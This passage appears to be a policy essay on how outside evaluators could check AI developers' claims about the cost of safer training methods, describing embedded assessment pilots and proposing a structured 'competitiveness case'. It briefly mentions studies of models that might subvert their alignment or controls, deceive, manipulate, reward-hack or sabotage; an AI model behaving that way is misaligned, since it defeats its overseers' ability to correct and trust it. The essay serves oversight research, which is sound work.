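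### Checking a comparison that few can run

Only a few companies can compare two training methods on a frontier model, and all of them have an interest in the result. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work. METR, a non-profit, is one of the better-funded evaluators of frontier models, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about 16 hours.

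Outsiders could instead check the company's own comparison from the inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, that METR will publish its risk assessments, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Anthropic gives compute and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Calculating an alignment tax requires those details, so inside access may be the only way for an outsider to check one.

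OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether such intentions would show in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

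These projects could provide good evidence about whether a training method is safe, but none of them sets out to measure how much using it would reduce a developer's competitiveness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Apollo Research did obtain the right to disclose the conditions it worked under, so readers can at least judge how much weight to give its findings.

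Outsiders could check a comparison of training methods much as METR has reviewed risk reports. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its argument. For a later risk report that relied substantially on unpublished evidence, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers of a competitiveness argument might use a similar checklist, asking the company to confirm the conditions of a fair comparison, such as equal budgets, complete tuning records, and the same settings in the safety tests as in the capability tests.

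Evaluators could check most of these answers against the company's logs and run both finished models on private tasks. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Their aim is to slow AI development, but the same audit could show whether the two methods had equal compute budgets.

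It is hard to audit how much effort a company put into tuning a safe training method, because a company that doesn't want to adopt the method can deliberately waste the tuning runs. If the method's inventors did the tuning instead, they would need access to the company's systems, as an auditor would.

Outside evaluators also have little power over a company that ignores them. Karpf notes that banking regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR can't do. But a developer that wants rivals or regulators to believe its cost figures has an incentive to cooperate, since they would have little reason to trust figures that nobody else has checked.

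### The top levels of a competitiveness case

Safety cases are a standard way in other industries to present an argument that depends on several kinds of evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The developer first defines the system and the setting, then breaks the broad claim into more specific ones, such as that nobody will steal the model's weights. The developer then supports each one with evidence, first for parts of the system and then for how the parts interact.

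A competitiveness case could have the same structure. For the coding agent, the top claim might be that over the next two generations, safe training will require at most 30 per cent more inference compute than the unaligned benchmark, and that the company can afford this. The second level would divide that claim into five smaller claims.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
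| The trained agent meets a fixed safety target | Reward code, approvals, and tests during and after training | Safety researchers with inside access |
| The unrestricted agent is as good as the same budget allows | Tuning records, with a team trying to improve the baseline | Evaluators inside the company, rival developers |
| The safe agent's loss is within the margin on work that matters | Private tests, including long and valuable tasks | Evaluators, large customers |
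| The loss will stay within the margin for two generations | Predictions published before the larger models are trained | Evaluators, later |
| The company can bear the cost | Prices, sales and rivals' behaviour | Executives, investors, regulators |

All five sub-claims have to be true. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the whole case has only a 59 per cent chance. But they don't all need the same standard of proof. Clymer and colleagues suggest lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, and give 0.1 per cent as an example threshold for catastrophe. An error about price would cost the company money, but the company could correct it with its next model. The first sub-claim needs far stronger evidence than the last because an error about the safety target might be impossible to correct.

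Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", with at least as much expert effort as the developer's own case, because evaluators may not notice what a developer has left out. A competitiveness case would need two opposing groups, one arguing that the method is less competitive than the company claims and the other that it is less safe. Both groups would have to examine the same version of the method, with the same settings.

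Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model. Decisions would rest on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and auditors might favour some companies over others. This objection applies fully to the first sub-claim in the table but less to the second and third, because researchers can measure scores and computing budgets much better than the chance of a catastrophe.

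Pressure to continue would also affect who bears the burden of proof. If developers may use the unrestricted method until somebody proves that the safe one is competitive, an inconclusive comparison changes nothing, so a company that dislikes the safe method benefits from running a small or careless test. If a regulator instead made developers prove that the safe method was too expensive, they would have a reason to run a large test, but also to make the safe method look bad. Under either rule, someone without a stake in the result would still need to see the records.
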